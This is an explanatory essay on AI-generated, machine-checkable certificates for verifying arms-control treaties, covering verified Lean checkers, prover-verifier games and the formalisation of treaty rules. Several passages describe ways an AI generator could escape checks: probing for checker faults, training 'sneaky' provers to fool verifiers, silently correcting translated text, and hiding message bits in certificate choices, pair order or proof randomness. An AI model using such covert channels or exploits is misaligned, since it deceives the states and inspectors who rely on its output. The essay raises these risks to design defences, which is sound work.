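Testing and bug hunts can find only some of the faults in a checker. A mathematical proof that the checker never accepts a false statement gives stronger assurance. Con-leche was the first Lean checker written in Lean to come with such a proof, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

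Con-leche's proof assigns a set to every statement in Lean and treats a proof of the statement as a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche's proof shows that whatever the program accepts matches this assignment, so if the program accepted a proof of a contradiction, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This guarantee assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. Mathematicians commonly treat a version of set theory as the foundation of their subject, so two governments could probably accept that assumption.

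Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory while it ran. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Con-leche doesn't have to justify its steps at run time because the proof covers every run in advance. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the software that supports it while it runs. To reduce the risk from faults in either, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler as well, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected against compiler faults. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and a state that distrusts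 that kernel would want to check that proof with another program too.

Proofs of this kind can also cover much smaller checkers. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (2026) shows that every Kochen–Specker set, a certain kind of set of directions in space, contains at least 25 directions. Untrusted search programs do most of the computation, and small special-purpose checkers examine their output. A proof in Lean shows that those checkers are sound. The trusted base consists of Lean's kernel and Mathlib, a 35-line specification, and the compiler and runtime used to run the checkers. Two states could similarly prove once that a short program accepts only genuine matchings of missile sightings, then run it on each new set of photographs without writing another formal proof.

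### An acceptance rule for two states

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to, but a state could ask its generator to do just that. Certificates from a rival therefore need the most cautious treatment. The following procedure adapts what the Lean community did in November:

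1. The two states agree on the logic, the file format, the permitted axioms and the exact statement that the generator must prove.
2. Each state writes its own checker from the written rules of the logic, without copying the other's code, and lets the other inspect it.
3. The state making the claim exports the proof as an inert file, one that contains only data. Both states compute the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, to confirm that they have the same file.
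4. Each state runs its checker on its own machines, disconnected from any network. The checker also confirms that the proof ends in the agreed statement and uses only the permitted axioms.
5. The claim counts as proved only if all the checkers accept.

The inert file matters because Lean source code can run programs while Lean compiles it. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, before first trying to compile it, in case the code deleted files. A hostile program could also interfere with the kernel. Several faults on the August list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) could be exploited only in this way, although others also affected exported files. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a low-level text routine, outside the kernel, that made Lean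 show check marks next to a nonsensical proof. Version 4.34 fixed this fault, but Alpöge's library used 4.33.1, so a successful compilation would have been weak evidence without the separate checks of the export.

Under this procedure, neither state has to trust the other's checker. A false Russian claim would have to get past the American checker, so Russia would gain nothing by rigging its own. The American checker could still have a fault that Russia knows about and keeps secret. Each government could therefore also run private checkers that its rival has never seen and so cannot search for faults.

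Writing the checkers separately helps only if the programs really differ. In the Collatz case, Lean4lean had the same fault as Lean's kernel because part of it was ported from the official code. Nanoda is an independent implementation, yet it had one of the faults that Lean fixed in August. If both governments asked the same AI model to write their checkers, the two programs might well contain the same mistake.

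The rule also has a drawback, because a single checker can block a true claim. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the Riemann proof because they could not process one of its definitions. They found no error in the proof, and Sutherland recorded the result as "not a rejection". The version of lean4lean supplied with a newer release of Lean could not read the older core library that the proof used. If the two states had agreed to use those versions, a valid certificate would have failed.

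An agreement therefore has to distinguish rejecting a certificate from declining it. A checker rejects a certificate when it finds a step that breaks a rule. Its owner should have to identify the step and the rule so the other side can examine them. The claim may still be true, as with a wrong pair of factors. If the checker instead meets a definition it doesn't support, reaches a time limit or runs out of memory, it declines the certificate without reaching a verdict. The claimant should then get a fixed period to submit the proof in a simpler form, which is usually easier than changing the checker and inspecting it again. Neither result should count as evidence of a treaty violation. Without such rules, a state could delay any claim by reporting that its checker had declined.

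The two states also need a rule for repairs. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz fault within an hour, but a government might take months to inspect and approve a new version, and would meanwhile be using a checker with a publicly known fault. The states could stop accepting new certificates until both had installed the repair. They should also keep every certificate they have accepted, so that they can recheck them with the repaired checkers.

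## How a large model produces certificates

A generator must produce a certificate before a checker can verify it, and finding the certificate is usually harder than checking it. Computer scientists were already leaving the search to an untrusted generator in the 1990s, long before large AI models existed.

### Proof-carrying code

An application can run faster if it can install some of its own code in the operating system's core, but faulty or hostile code there can crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such code should come with a proof that it is safe. They called the combination *proof-carrying code*.

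The operating system publishes a safety policy. A fixed procedure turns the policy and a given piece of code into a logical formula, and a proof of the formula guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The supplier computes the formula, proves it and attaches the proof to the code. The operating system recomputes the formula from the received code and checks the proof against it. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula normally changes and the proof fails the check. Any altered code that still passes the check also obeys the policy.

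Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. Their proof-finding program took 5 to 10 seconds per filter. The checker, about five pages of code, took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds. Sometimes the proof-finding program could not prove facts as simple as "a number greater than zero is at least zero", and a programmer had to add the fact as an axiom. A state could not add axioms for its generator like this, because both sides have to agree on them beforehand.

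Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that code suppliers can also change the code to make the proof easier, for example by inserting a test before a risky operation. Similarly, a state that cannot prove a claim from its existing records could take more measurements until a short proof exists.

### Search, submission and repair

A large model goes through much the same steps, with more guesswork. To certify the earlier claim that canister 12 is light enough to be exempt from inspection, the generator searches the records for support and finds the treaty rule and a weighing. It translates both into the checker's format and submits them. If it has cited the weighing of canister 21 by mistake, the checker rejects the certificate and reports the mismatch. The generator then uses the message to find the right entry and submits again.

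*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that produces machine-checkable proofs in mathematics. One model translates an English statement into Lean, and a server checks that the translation is well formed. Another model writes a proof and corrects it using Lean's responses, by default with two attempts per pass and up to 32 passes. If every attempt fails, the system splits the problem into smaller ones. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, it produced a sketch with five parts to be proved separately and then combined.

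Because the system also translates the statement, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Under the acceptance rule for two states, the generator would start from the agreed formal statement and supply only the proof.

A state would probably run the whole loop on its own copy of the checker and send only the finished certificate, since failed attempts could reveal a lot about its records. The same loop also lets an adversarial generator search for faults in the checker.

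### Training models to give checkable answers

A model can learn to give right answers without learning to justify them. Several groups have tried to train models to do both. They call the generator the *prover* and the checker the *verifier*, although in some experiments the verifier is a neural network, which nobody can inspect line by line.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two small networks against each other. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a ten-by-ten image but could look at only part of the image. The prover saw all of it and told the verifier where to look. The researchers rewarded the verifier for right answers, and the prover for getting the verifier to name one particular colour, whether or not it was the right one.

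The researchers then froze the verifier and kept trying to fool it. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 against a prover with extra training and 0.99 against messages they had optimised directly. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover scored zero on both tests.

The order of moves also matters. If the prover settles its strategy first, the verifier can adapt to it, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If the verifier chooses its rule after seeing the case, it can pick the answer directly and ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues proved that every stable outcome of the game is reliable when the verifier commits to its rule before the prover moves and before seeing the case. This is a reason for a treaty to finalize the checker before anyone submits a claim.

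Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models and school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately. The researchers then trained a model in two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that a smaller verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In each round they trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

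Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful solutions. But the model solved fewer problems than one rewarded for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing effort, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

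None of this establishes soundness. Kirchner and colleagues concede that their attacks were far from exhaustive, and a rival state could keep searching for a wrong solution that passes. This kind of training is better suited to writing explanations for human inspectors than to producing certificates.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, kept the verifier as a fixed, hand-written program. Their small model, with 6.3 million parameters, received two numbers up to 10,000 and had to output their greatest common divisor with a certificate. The certificate consists of the two multipliers that the extended version of Euclid's algorithm produces, such as 4 and −5 for 252 and 198. No wrong answer can pass this check, however the model was trained. The researchers tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

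| Training | Right answer | Accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted certificates | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training on the intermediate steps, which came from Euclid's algorithm, took 100,000 iterations, while training with rewards took four million. But training with rewards doesn't require anyone to supply worked certificates, and developers have since widely adopted this kind of training for large language models. The method, presented at a conference in 2025 in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, still needs a separate model for each kind of question.

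Later research varies the set-up. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows several provers and tests language models on checking code. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second one to translate its solution into checkable form. The solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, though nobody has measured the gain with human readers. This approach would suit a state that has a good analytical model and does not want to retrain it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a human reviewer who can make mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

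### Certificates for an agent's actions

An AI *agent* not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as approving an invoice. A digital signature shows who requested an action, and a log shows afterwards what happened, but neither proves beforehand that the action obeys the rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that the agent attach such a proof to its request.

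Gabbay's method turns a rule into an expression that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails. "x equals y" becomes the squared difference $(x-y)^2$. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of nonnegative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

Suppose an agent keeps the books of a missile depot and asks to ship some canisters. The stock afterwards (a) must equal the stock before (b) minus the shipment (s), and the destination (d) must be site 3 or site 7. The rule becomes

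$$(a-(b-s))^2 + (d-3)^2(d-7)^2 = 0.$$

| Before | Shipped | After | Destination | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 34 | 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Rule met |
| 40 | 6 | 35 | 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | One canister too many in the books |
| 40 | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 + 16 = 16 | Forbidden destination |

Without the squares, an error of +1 in one part of a rule could cancel an error of −1 in another.

Anyone who has these four numbers can do the sum, so a certificate is useful when the figures are secret or there are millions of them. A cryptographic program produces a short proof that figures satisfying the equation exist. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to repeat the agent's work or, with a zero-knowledge proof, see the figures.

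If the stock figures are hidden, however, the agent could invent any number for b and set a to b − 6. The equation would hold, so the proof would be valid but worthless. The receiving system therefore needs something that ties the proof to the real figures, such as a *commitment*. This is a short cryptographic value, published in advance, that prevents anyone from changing the figures later.

Soundness is also weaker here than for a list of matched missiles, because it depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small chance of error. Gabbay's paper sets out the mathematics and a plan, and a practical implementation is still under way. Gabbay also acknowledges that a certificate cannot show that the rule was sensible or that the program translating it into equations was free of bugs.

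### What a missing certificate means

In the second row of the divisor experiment, the model gave the right answer for 988 pairs in 1,000 but a valid certificate for only 603. For the other 385 correct answers, the certificate was missing or wrong.

A certificate can also fail because of its form. One of Gabbay's examples certifies powers of two. To prove that 2² = 4, the certificate must also list 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and each line must point to the one it relies on. The checker rejects a certificate that lists only 2² = 4. It even rejects one that lists all three equations correctly if the last line, which relies on nothing, points to a line that does not exist.

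Sometimes a part of a model works correctly but has no certificate because the proof method is too narrow. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports proofs that certain trained parts of language models answer questions correctly at every problem size. The proof method missed some of these parts, and the researchers had to widen it three times to certify them, without changing the parts themselves.

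Suppose a treaty called for 500 certified claims a year and a state's generator could certify 96 per cent of true claims. Even if the state complied fully, it would fail to certify about 20 claims a year, or 200 if the generator could certify only 60 per cent. Treating each failure as a violation would produce so many false accusations that a real violation would be hard to identify.

If a missing certificate had no consequences, a violator would never submit one. A sensible rule would have the parties check the claim by whatever method they would have used without certificates, such as a visit by inspectors. The state would then have a reason to produce certificates, because they save it from visits, and a software failure would not lead to an accusation.

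### True claims that do not matter

The safety policy for packet filters controlled which parts of memory a filter could read and write, and it ensured that the filter would finish. It did not require the filter to pick the right messages, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed.

The number of accepted certificates is a poor measure of compliance, because a model optimized to produce certificates could fill a treaty archive with trivial ones. It might prove that every column in a declaration adds up, that no serial number appears twice, and that all dates fall within the reporting year. A state could present ten thousand such certificates as evidence of good conduct without addressing its rival's actual concern, such as a group of canisters that nobody has weighed.

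In proof-carrying code, the side that bears the risk writes the policy, and the supplier must prove that the code meets it. A treaty could do the same by listing the claims that need certificates and letting each side request more certificates from an agreed menu. The generator would then choose only how to prove each claim.

### What a certificate's form can give away

Even the choice of proof can reveal secret information. In the example with six missiles and five sightings, the photographs fit the declaration in two ways, because sighting 5 could be missile E or missile F. If the declaring state's generator uses secret records to pick the true pairing, the certificate shows the rival which missile was on the road in sighting 5.

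The choice can also carry a deliberate message, because the checker would accept every version of the certificate. A disloyal official, or the AI system itself, could use E to mean 0 and F to mean 1 to send one bit out of a secure building in a file that everyone expects to leave it. The order of the pairs can carry far more. Five pairs can appear in 120 orders. With 500 pairs, the order alone could carry about 3,770 bits, enough for 470 characters of ordinary text.

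A *canonical format* removes such choices by allowing only one way to write each certificate. The parties could require the pairs to be listed in order of sighting number and, where several matchings exist, require the one that comes first alphabetically, which here means E. Anyone can compute this matching from the positions and photographs that both sides already have, so the rival learns nothing new from it. The checker can recompute it to check that the generator followed the rule.

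Long formal proofs are harder to standardise. Necula's encoding gives each proof exactly one standard form, but a claim can have many different proofs, and there is no practical general method for finding the one that comes first in a fixed order. Fixed names and a ban on unused steps would reduce the room for hidden messages but not eliminate it.

Zero-knowledge proofs address the other danger, that a rival learns secrets from the certificate. They do not automatically prevent hidden messages, because making a proof normally requires random numbers, and a generator that picks those numbers can hide a message in them. A state can keep the generator out of this step by having it pass an ordinary certificate to a small program inside the secure building, which makes the proof with random numbers from a separate device. Only the proof leaves the building, but its length and production time could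 still reveal information, so the parties would also need to agree on a standard size and a delivery schedule.

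## Writing treaty obligations as checkable conditions

A checker tests only the exact statement the two states agreed on, so somebody first has to turn the treaty's words into a predicate. Some treaty articles are already close to predicates, while others depend on words that no program can apply.

### New START's limits as three sums

New START limited land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. A missile can carry several warheads, each in its own re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. Article II of the *New START Treaty* sets three limits, and Article III gives the rules for counting toward them.

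Let M be the number of deployed missiles, $r_i$ the number of re-entry vehicles on missile i, and B the number of deployed heavy bombers. Each deployed missile sits in its own launcher, which is a silo, a vehicle or a submarine tube, so M is also the number of deployed launchers. Let N be the number of launchers and heavy bombers that are not deployed. A state complies if

$$M + B \le 700, \qquad \sum_i r_i + B \le 1550, \qquad M + B + N \le 800.$$

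Here is an invented small force:

| Part of the force | Deployed | Re-entry vehicles | Warheads under the treaty | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | 10 | 1 on each | 10 | 2 empty silos |
| ICBMs on vehicles | 5 | 4 on each | 20 | none |
| SLBMs | 14 | 4 on ten of them, 5 on the other four | 60 | 2 empty tubes |
| Heavy bombers | 6 | not applicable | 6 | 1 under repair |
| Total | 35 | | 96 | 5 |

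The three sums are 35, 96 and 40, all far below the limits. But the warhead total of 96 depends on a treaty rule that counts each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it carries. The total is therefore the same whether the six bombers are empty or full. If each can carry 16 nuclear cruise missiles, the force has 90 warheads ready to use when the bombers are empty and 186 when they are full.

The gap grows with the number of bombers. A state with 60 of them could put 1,490 warheads on missiles, reach exactly 1,550 under the treaty, and still load 960 weapons onto the bombers, for a physical total of 2,450. For this reason, New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. A certificate for the treaty count would prove compliance with the limit, but a minister who read it as a count of weapons would be misinformed.

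Other counting rules also replace a physical fact with something easier to check. A launch canister counts as containing a missile from when it leaves the facility where workers installed the missile until the missile is launched or removed for elimination, so nobody has to open it. A new silo starts to count when its door is first in place and closed. The limits applied only from February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force, so a program that ignored dates would have reported a violation in 2012, when the United States lawfully declared over 1,700 warheads.

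Even this treaty has a clause that a program cannot apply. It exempts missiles of a type "developed and tested solely to intercept" objects above the Earth's surface, and the word "solely" makes the exemption depend on the builders' purpose.

### Terms that resist translation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion or say how much energy one must release to count. The United States reads the ban as "zero yield", which rules out any experiment with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A physicist could state that as a precise condition, but the condition is not in the treaty, so a program that used it would be applying one country's interpretation.

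Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture" them. A bomb takes years of work, and the treaty does not specify when manufacture begins. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would count, and so would making components that are useful only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not count. Foster's test was the purpose of the activity, which the state's records may not show.

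The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. Waterworks use chlorine to purify drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, so the same tank of chlorine can be legal or illegal depending on how its owner plans to use it.

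The convention also lists chemicals, with thresholds that a program could apply. For instance, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. But the lists alone would leave gaps. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1 only in 2020. Until then, a program that checked only the lists would have missed them, although the general purpose criterion already covered them.

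Terms like these still allow predicates that can prove a violation but not compliance. Holding two tonnes of a Schedule 1 chemical is a violation, for example, but holding half a tonne may still be one. Foster's component test could become a list of parts in the same way.

### Duties, exceptions and code

*Deontic logic* is the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions. It adds an operator O, so that O*p* means "*p* is obligatory". An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. O*p* does not imply *p*, because states can break their duties. Checking New START's three sums doesn't require deontic logic, since the checker only compares numbers. Deontic logic becomes useful when one duty depends on the breach of another.

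Suppose a treaty forbids a missile from spending more than 30 days in transit (*e*) and requires a notification (*n*) if that happens. A natural translation is O(not *e*) and O(if *e* then *n*), where O means "it is obligatory that". But in standard deontic logic the second formula follows from the first, because "if *e* then *n*" is true whenever *e* is false. By the same reasoning, O(if *e* then not *n*) also follows, which appears to forbid the notification. The translation therefore fails to express the duty to notify.

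*Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) uses a logic with a separate operator for duties that arise from a breach. The logic is also *defeasible*, which means that an exception can override a general rule. New START, for example, bans concealment that impedes verification but exempts concealment practices at ICBM bases.

Governments have more practical experience with *rules as code*, which means publishing regulations as programs. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a programme in 2018, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language made for statutes. Catala places each line of code beside the legal text it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a lawyer and a programmer writing such code side by side, and explains that tax law suits the method because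 it is mostly calculation and has few terms that are open to interpretation. New START's counting rules share both features. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) already applies coded treaty rules to each update of a warhead database.

Careful coding by hand can still go wrong. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program to decide whether a Korean company was legally a small or medium enterprise in a given year, and compared its answers with listed companies' disclosures in 10,901 cases. The two agreed in 89 per cent. When the program left out a transitional provision that stands outside the main text of the law, agreement for 2015 to 2017 was only 83 to 86 per cent. One sentence of that provision has two possible readings, which give different answers in 189 cases. The disclosures fit Bae's reading in 130 of these and the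 other reading in 59, and Bae found no official ruling on which is correct.

### How well language models translate law

Some of the highest scores measure only whether the output is well-formed code, which can still get every case wrong. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python, and nearly all of the programs compiled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's Catala code for French tax law was syntactically valid.

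*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on translating descriptions of US tax cases into logic. A solver then combined the translations with rules that people had already coded. The answers were right for 81 to 87 per cent of yes-or-no questions and 72 to 88 per cent of tax amounts. GPT-4o got 82 per cent of the amounts right with this method, but only 10 per cent when it answered directly.

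Translating the law itself is harder. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 write programs from articles of Dutch environmental law, together with the required inputs and outputs. These programs gave the same answers as the ones behind the government's permit website in only 51 to 53 per cent of test scenarios. One program, about wind turbine noise, gave the same answer as the official version in just 30 per cent of cases, but their structures were so similar that a reviewer who compared diagrams of the two might well have approved it.

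Newer models are much better at a related task, translating university mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lean accepted 87 per cent of the statements written by an agent based on GPT-5.2, but that only 58 per cent also passed a check by two AI judges that they meant the same as the original. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83 per cent in a single attempt, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.2 itself. A further AI review attributed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejections to translation errors, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes.

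The legal experiments used older models. The latest ones would probably score higher, but they still could not find a yield threshold in a treaty that has none. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), a paper on European data protection law, found automatic translation most reliable where a rule has explicit trigger conditions. People still had to check narrow exceptions and duties that a party breaks by failing to act.

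### A correct proof of the wrong condition

New START allows a missile at most 30 days in transit between facilities. Suppose the parties record a departure day *d* and an arrival day *a* for each journey, and adopt the predicate that $a - d \le 30$ for every completed journey. This predicate doesn't cover missiles still in transit, a flaw that could go unnoticed for years. If a missile leaves a depot on 1 March and never arrives, then on 1 June the generator can still produce a valid proof that the state complies, even though the missile has been missing for 92 days.

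A better predicate requires $\min(a, t) - d \le 30$ for every journey, where *t* is the day of the check and *a* is treated as infinite until the missile arrives. Improving the kernel would not have exposed the original mistake, because the proof was correct.

Experts often make mistakes when writing formal specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to check the human-written formal specifications of 161 programming tasks and found 80 of them faulty. The collection's creators accepted every finding. People reviewing machine translations also miss errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 was asked to translate four legal statements into logic. The researcher noticed three of its failures only when writing the paper.

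A model can also do harm by correcting errors in the text it translates. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term *silent correction* for cases where the original statement is false and the translation is true. If a treaty contained a drafting error, a model might fix it without telling anyone, and the two states would then be checking an obligation that neither had ratified.

### Catching the wrong condition

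Negotiators can agree on test cases before anyone writes the predicate. Each case describes a situation and the answer both sides expect, such as 96 warheads for the force in the table, or a violation for the missile that never arrives. Disagreement about a case shows that the treaty text needs more work. Bae cites an experiment in which legally trained coders who encoded Australia's copyright act produced different versions unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Bae also warns that a program can score well merely because it encodes the examiner's reading of the law, so each state should write test cases for the other's translation. Old inspection records could supply more cases, but tests cover only the situations that somebody has thought of.

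As a second defence, each state can translate the article separately, and a program can then search for any case in which the two versions give different answers. If there is none, a proof that the versions are equivalent can serve as a certificate. With the two transit rules, the search would quickly find a journey that has lasted more than 30 days with no arrival. The volunteers who restated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file took a similar precaution.

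Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tried this kind of search on ten provisions of European Union law, each formalised by nine AI models. About half of the comparable pairs of versions disagreed on at least one case. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for police use. Legal commentators dispute the same clause. The search cannot reveal an error that both versions share, and two models made the same mistake in a consumer protection rule. As with checkers, the two governments should therefore use different AI models. Sosso and colleagues add that two conditions that nothing can satisfy are also equivalent, so the parties should confirm that some lawful situation passes.

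Some situations will fit neither the tests nor the definitions. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia announced in 2018, is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber, so a program following New START's counting rules would count it as zero. The treaty let either side raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" with a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. A predicate can support such a clause by returning a third answer, "refer to the commission", for any item outside the agreed categories. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives the AI reviewers of mathematical translations a comparable option, "not decidable", for wording that can reasonably be read in more than one way.

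The parties also have to decide whether the text or the program prevails when they conflict. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) suggests that the formal version could be the law. In the transit example, that would have made it legal for a missile to disappear. Letting the text prevail seems safer, but the parties could then challenge a certificate that had already been accepted, and someone would have to hear the case. *Smart treaties* (2025), which considers treaties written as self-executing programs, concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party must arbitrate. The US-Russian joint commissions could not arbitrate, because they could act only when both states agreed.

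### Why negotiators may want ambiguity

Diplomats sometimes choose a vague word on purpose so that each side can accept it while reading it differently, a practice called *constructive ambiguity*. Requiring treaty obligations to be written as predicates would remove this option and force the parties to state their disagreements before signing.

The test ban treaty, for example, has no technical definition of a nuclear explosion. The nuclear powers came to the talks with different ideas about which very small experiments should remain legal. The US government decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. It might have required the five nuclear powers to discuss secret experiments in front of states without nuclear weapons, and any stated threshold would have shown those states how far they could go. The treaty might not exist if its negotiators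 had insisted on a numerical threshold.

The disagreement returned in 2019, when the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the treaty's text contains no standard for judging either statement. The ABM Treaty similarly allowed radars for tracking objects in space but gave no test for telling them from early-warning radars, so the Soviet Union could argue that its Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking.

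Whether ambiguity is worth accepting depends on the alternative. If the only alternative is no treaty, a vague one can still restrain most behaviour, since large nuclear tests are explosions on any reading. If the parties could have agreed on a definition with a few more months of work, they have only postponed the argument until one of them is accused of a violation. Negotiators could also make different choices within the same treaty, putting the counting rules in a coded annex and leaving contested words in the main text, with a clause stating that an accepted certificate settles only the obligations in the annex.

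## Sensors, data and definitions that a certificate takes on trust

In the earlier example, the certificate that exempts canister 12 from inspection relies on a recorded weight of 28 kilograms. A checker can confirm that this is below the 30-kilogram limit, but it cannot weigh the canister. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on how the weight was measured and recorded.

### From the canister to the claim

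The weight passes through several stages before it reaches the checker, and the *host*, the state whose items are under inspection, could falsify it at any of them.

| Stage | How the host could cheat | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Object: canister 12 stands on a scale | Put the number 12 on a lighter canister | A numbered seal that breaks if anyone removes it |
| Sensor: the scale turns the load into a voltage | Adjust the scale to read low | Test weights that the inspectors bring; a random choice between duplicate scales |
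| Signal: the voltage travels to a recorder | Fit a device in the cable that lowers it | A sealed housing in the joint custody of both sides |
| File: the recorder stores "12, 28.0 kg, 4 March" | Edit the entry or substitute an old one | A digital signature that covers the weight, number and date |
| Claim: the generator cites the file | Cite the weighing of canister 21 | The checker |

The *provenance* of data is the record of where they came from and who could have altered them. One way to protect it is with a *digital signature*, a code that a device computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the file has changed. But a rigged scale produces false weights with valid signatures. Inspectors may also have a motive to cheat, since a forged heavy reading would support an accusation, so both sides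 should sign each file and keep a copy.

Some cryptographic proof systems let a false claim pass with a probability of $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody has compromised the scale, a false claim gets through with a probability of at most $0.01 + 2^{-128}$. The assurance is about 99 per cent, and a stronger proof system would not noticeably improve it. If each of the first four stages in the table had an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise, the assurance would fall to about 96 per cent.

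A second scale could reduce the risk to one in 10,000 if both scales had to agree and their risks were independent, which they would not be if the same technician serviced both. A safer method is for the host to supply ten scales. The inspectors pick one at random for the weighing, then take the other nine home and dismantle them. If the host rigs one scale, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors use it. If the host rigs more than one, the inspectors take at least one rigged scale home. The host's chance of success is therefore at most 10 per cent, provided that dismantling a rigged scale exposes the fault.

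Inspectors must also be sure that nobody later swaps the chosen instrument. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a detector with an optical fingerprint. The inspectors first record how the detector scatters laser light from many positions and angles. Later they pick a few of those positions and angles at random, and the host repeats the measurements. A substitute detector would scatter the light differently.

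### Information barriers

Disclosing a canister's weight may be harmless, but a warhead's shape and composition are among the secrets a state guards most closely. New START avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty on dismantling warheads could not avoid it, because a state might hand over fakes and keep the real weapons.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A more detailed radiation measurement could show how to build the warhead or how to defeat it.

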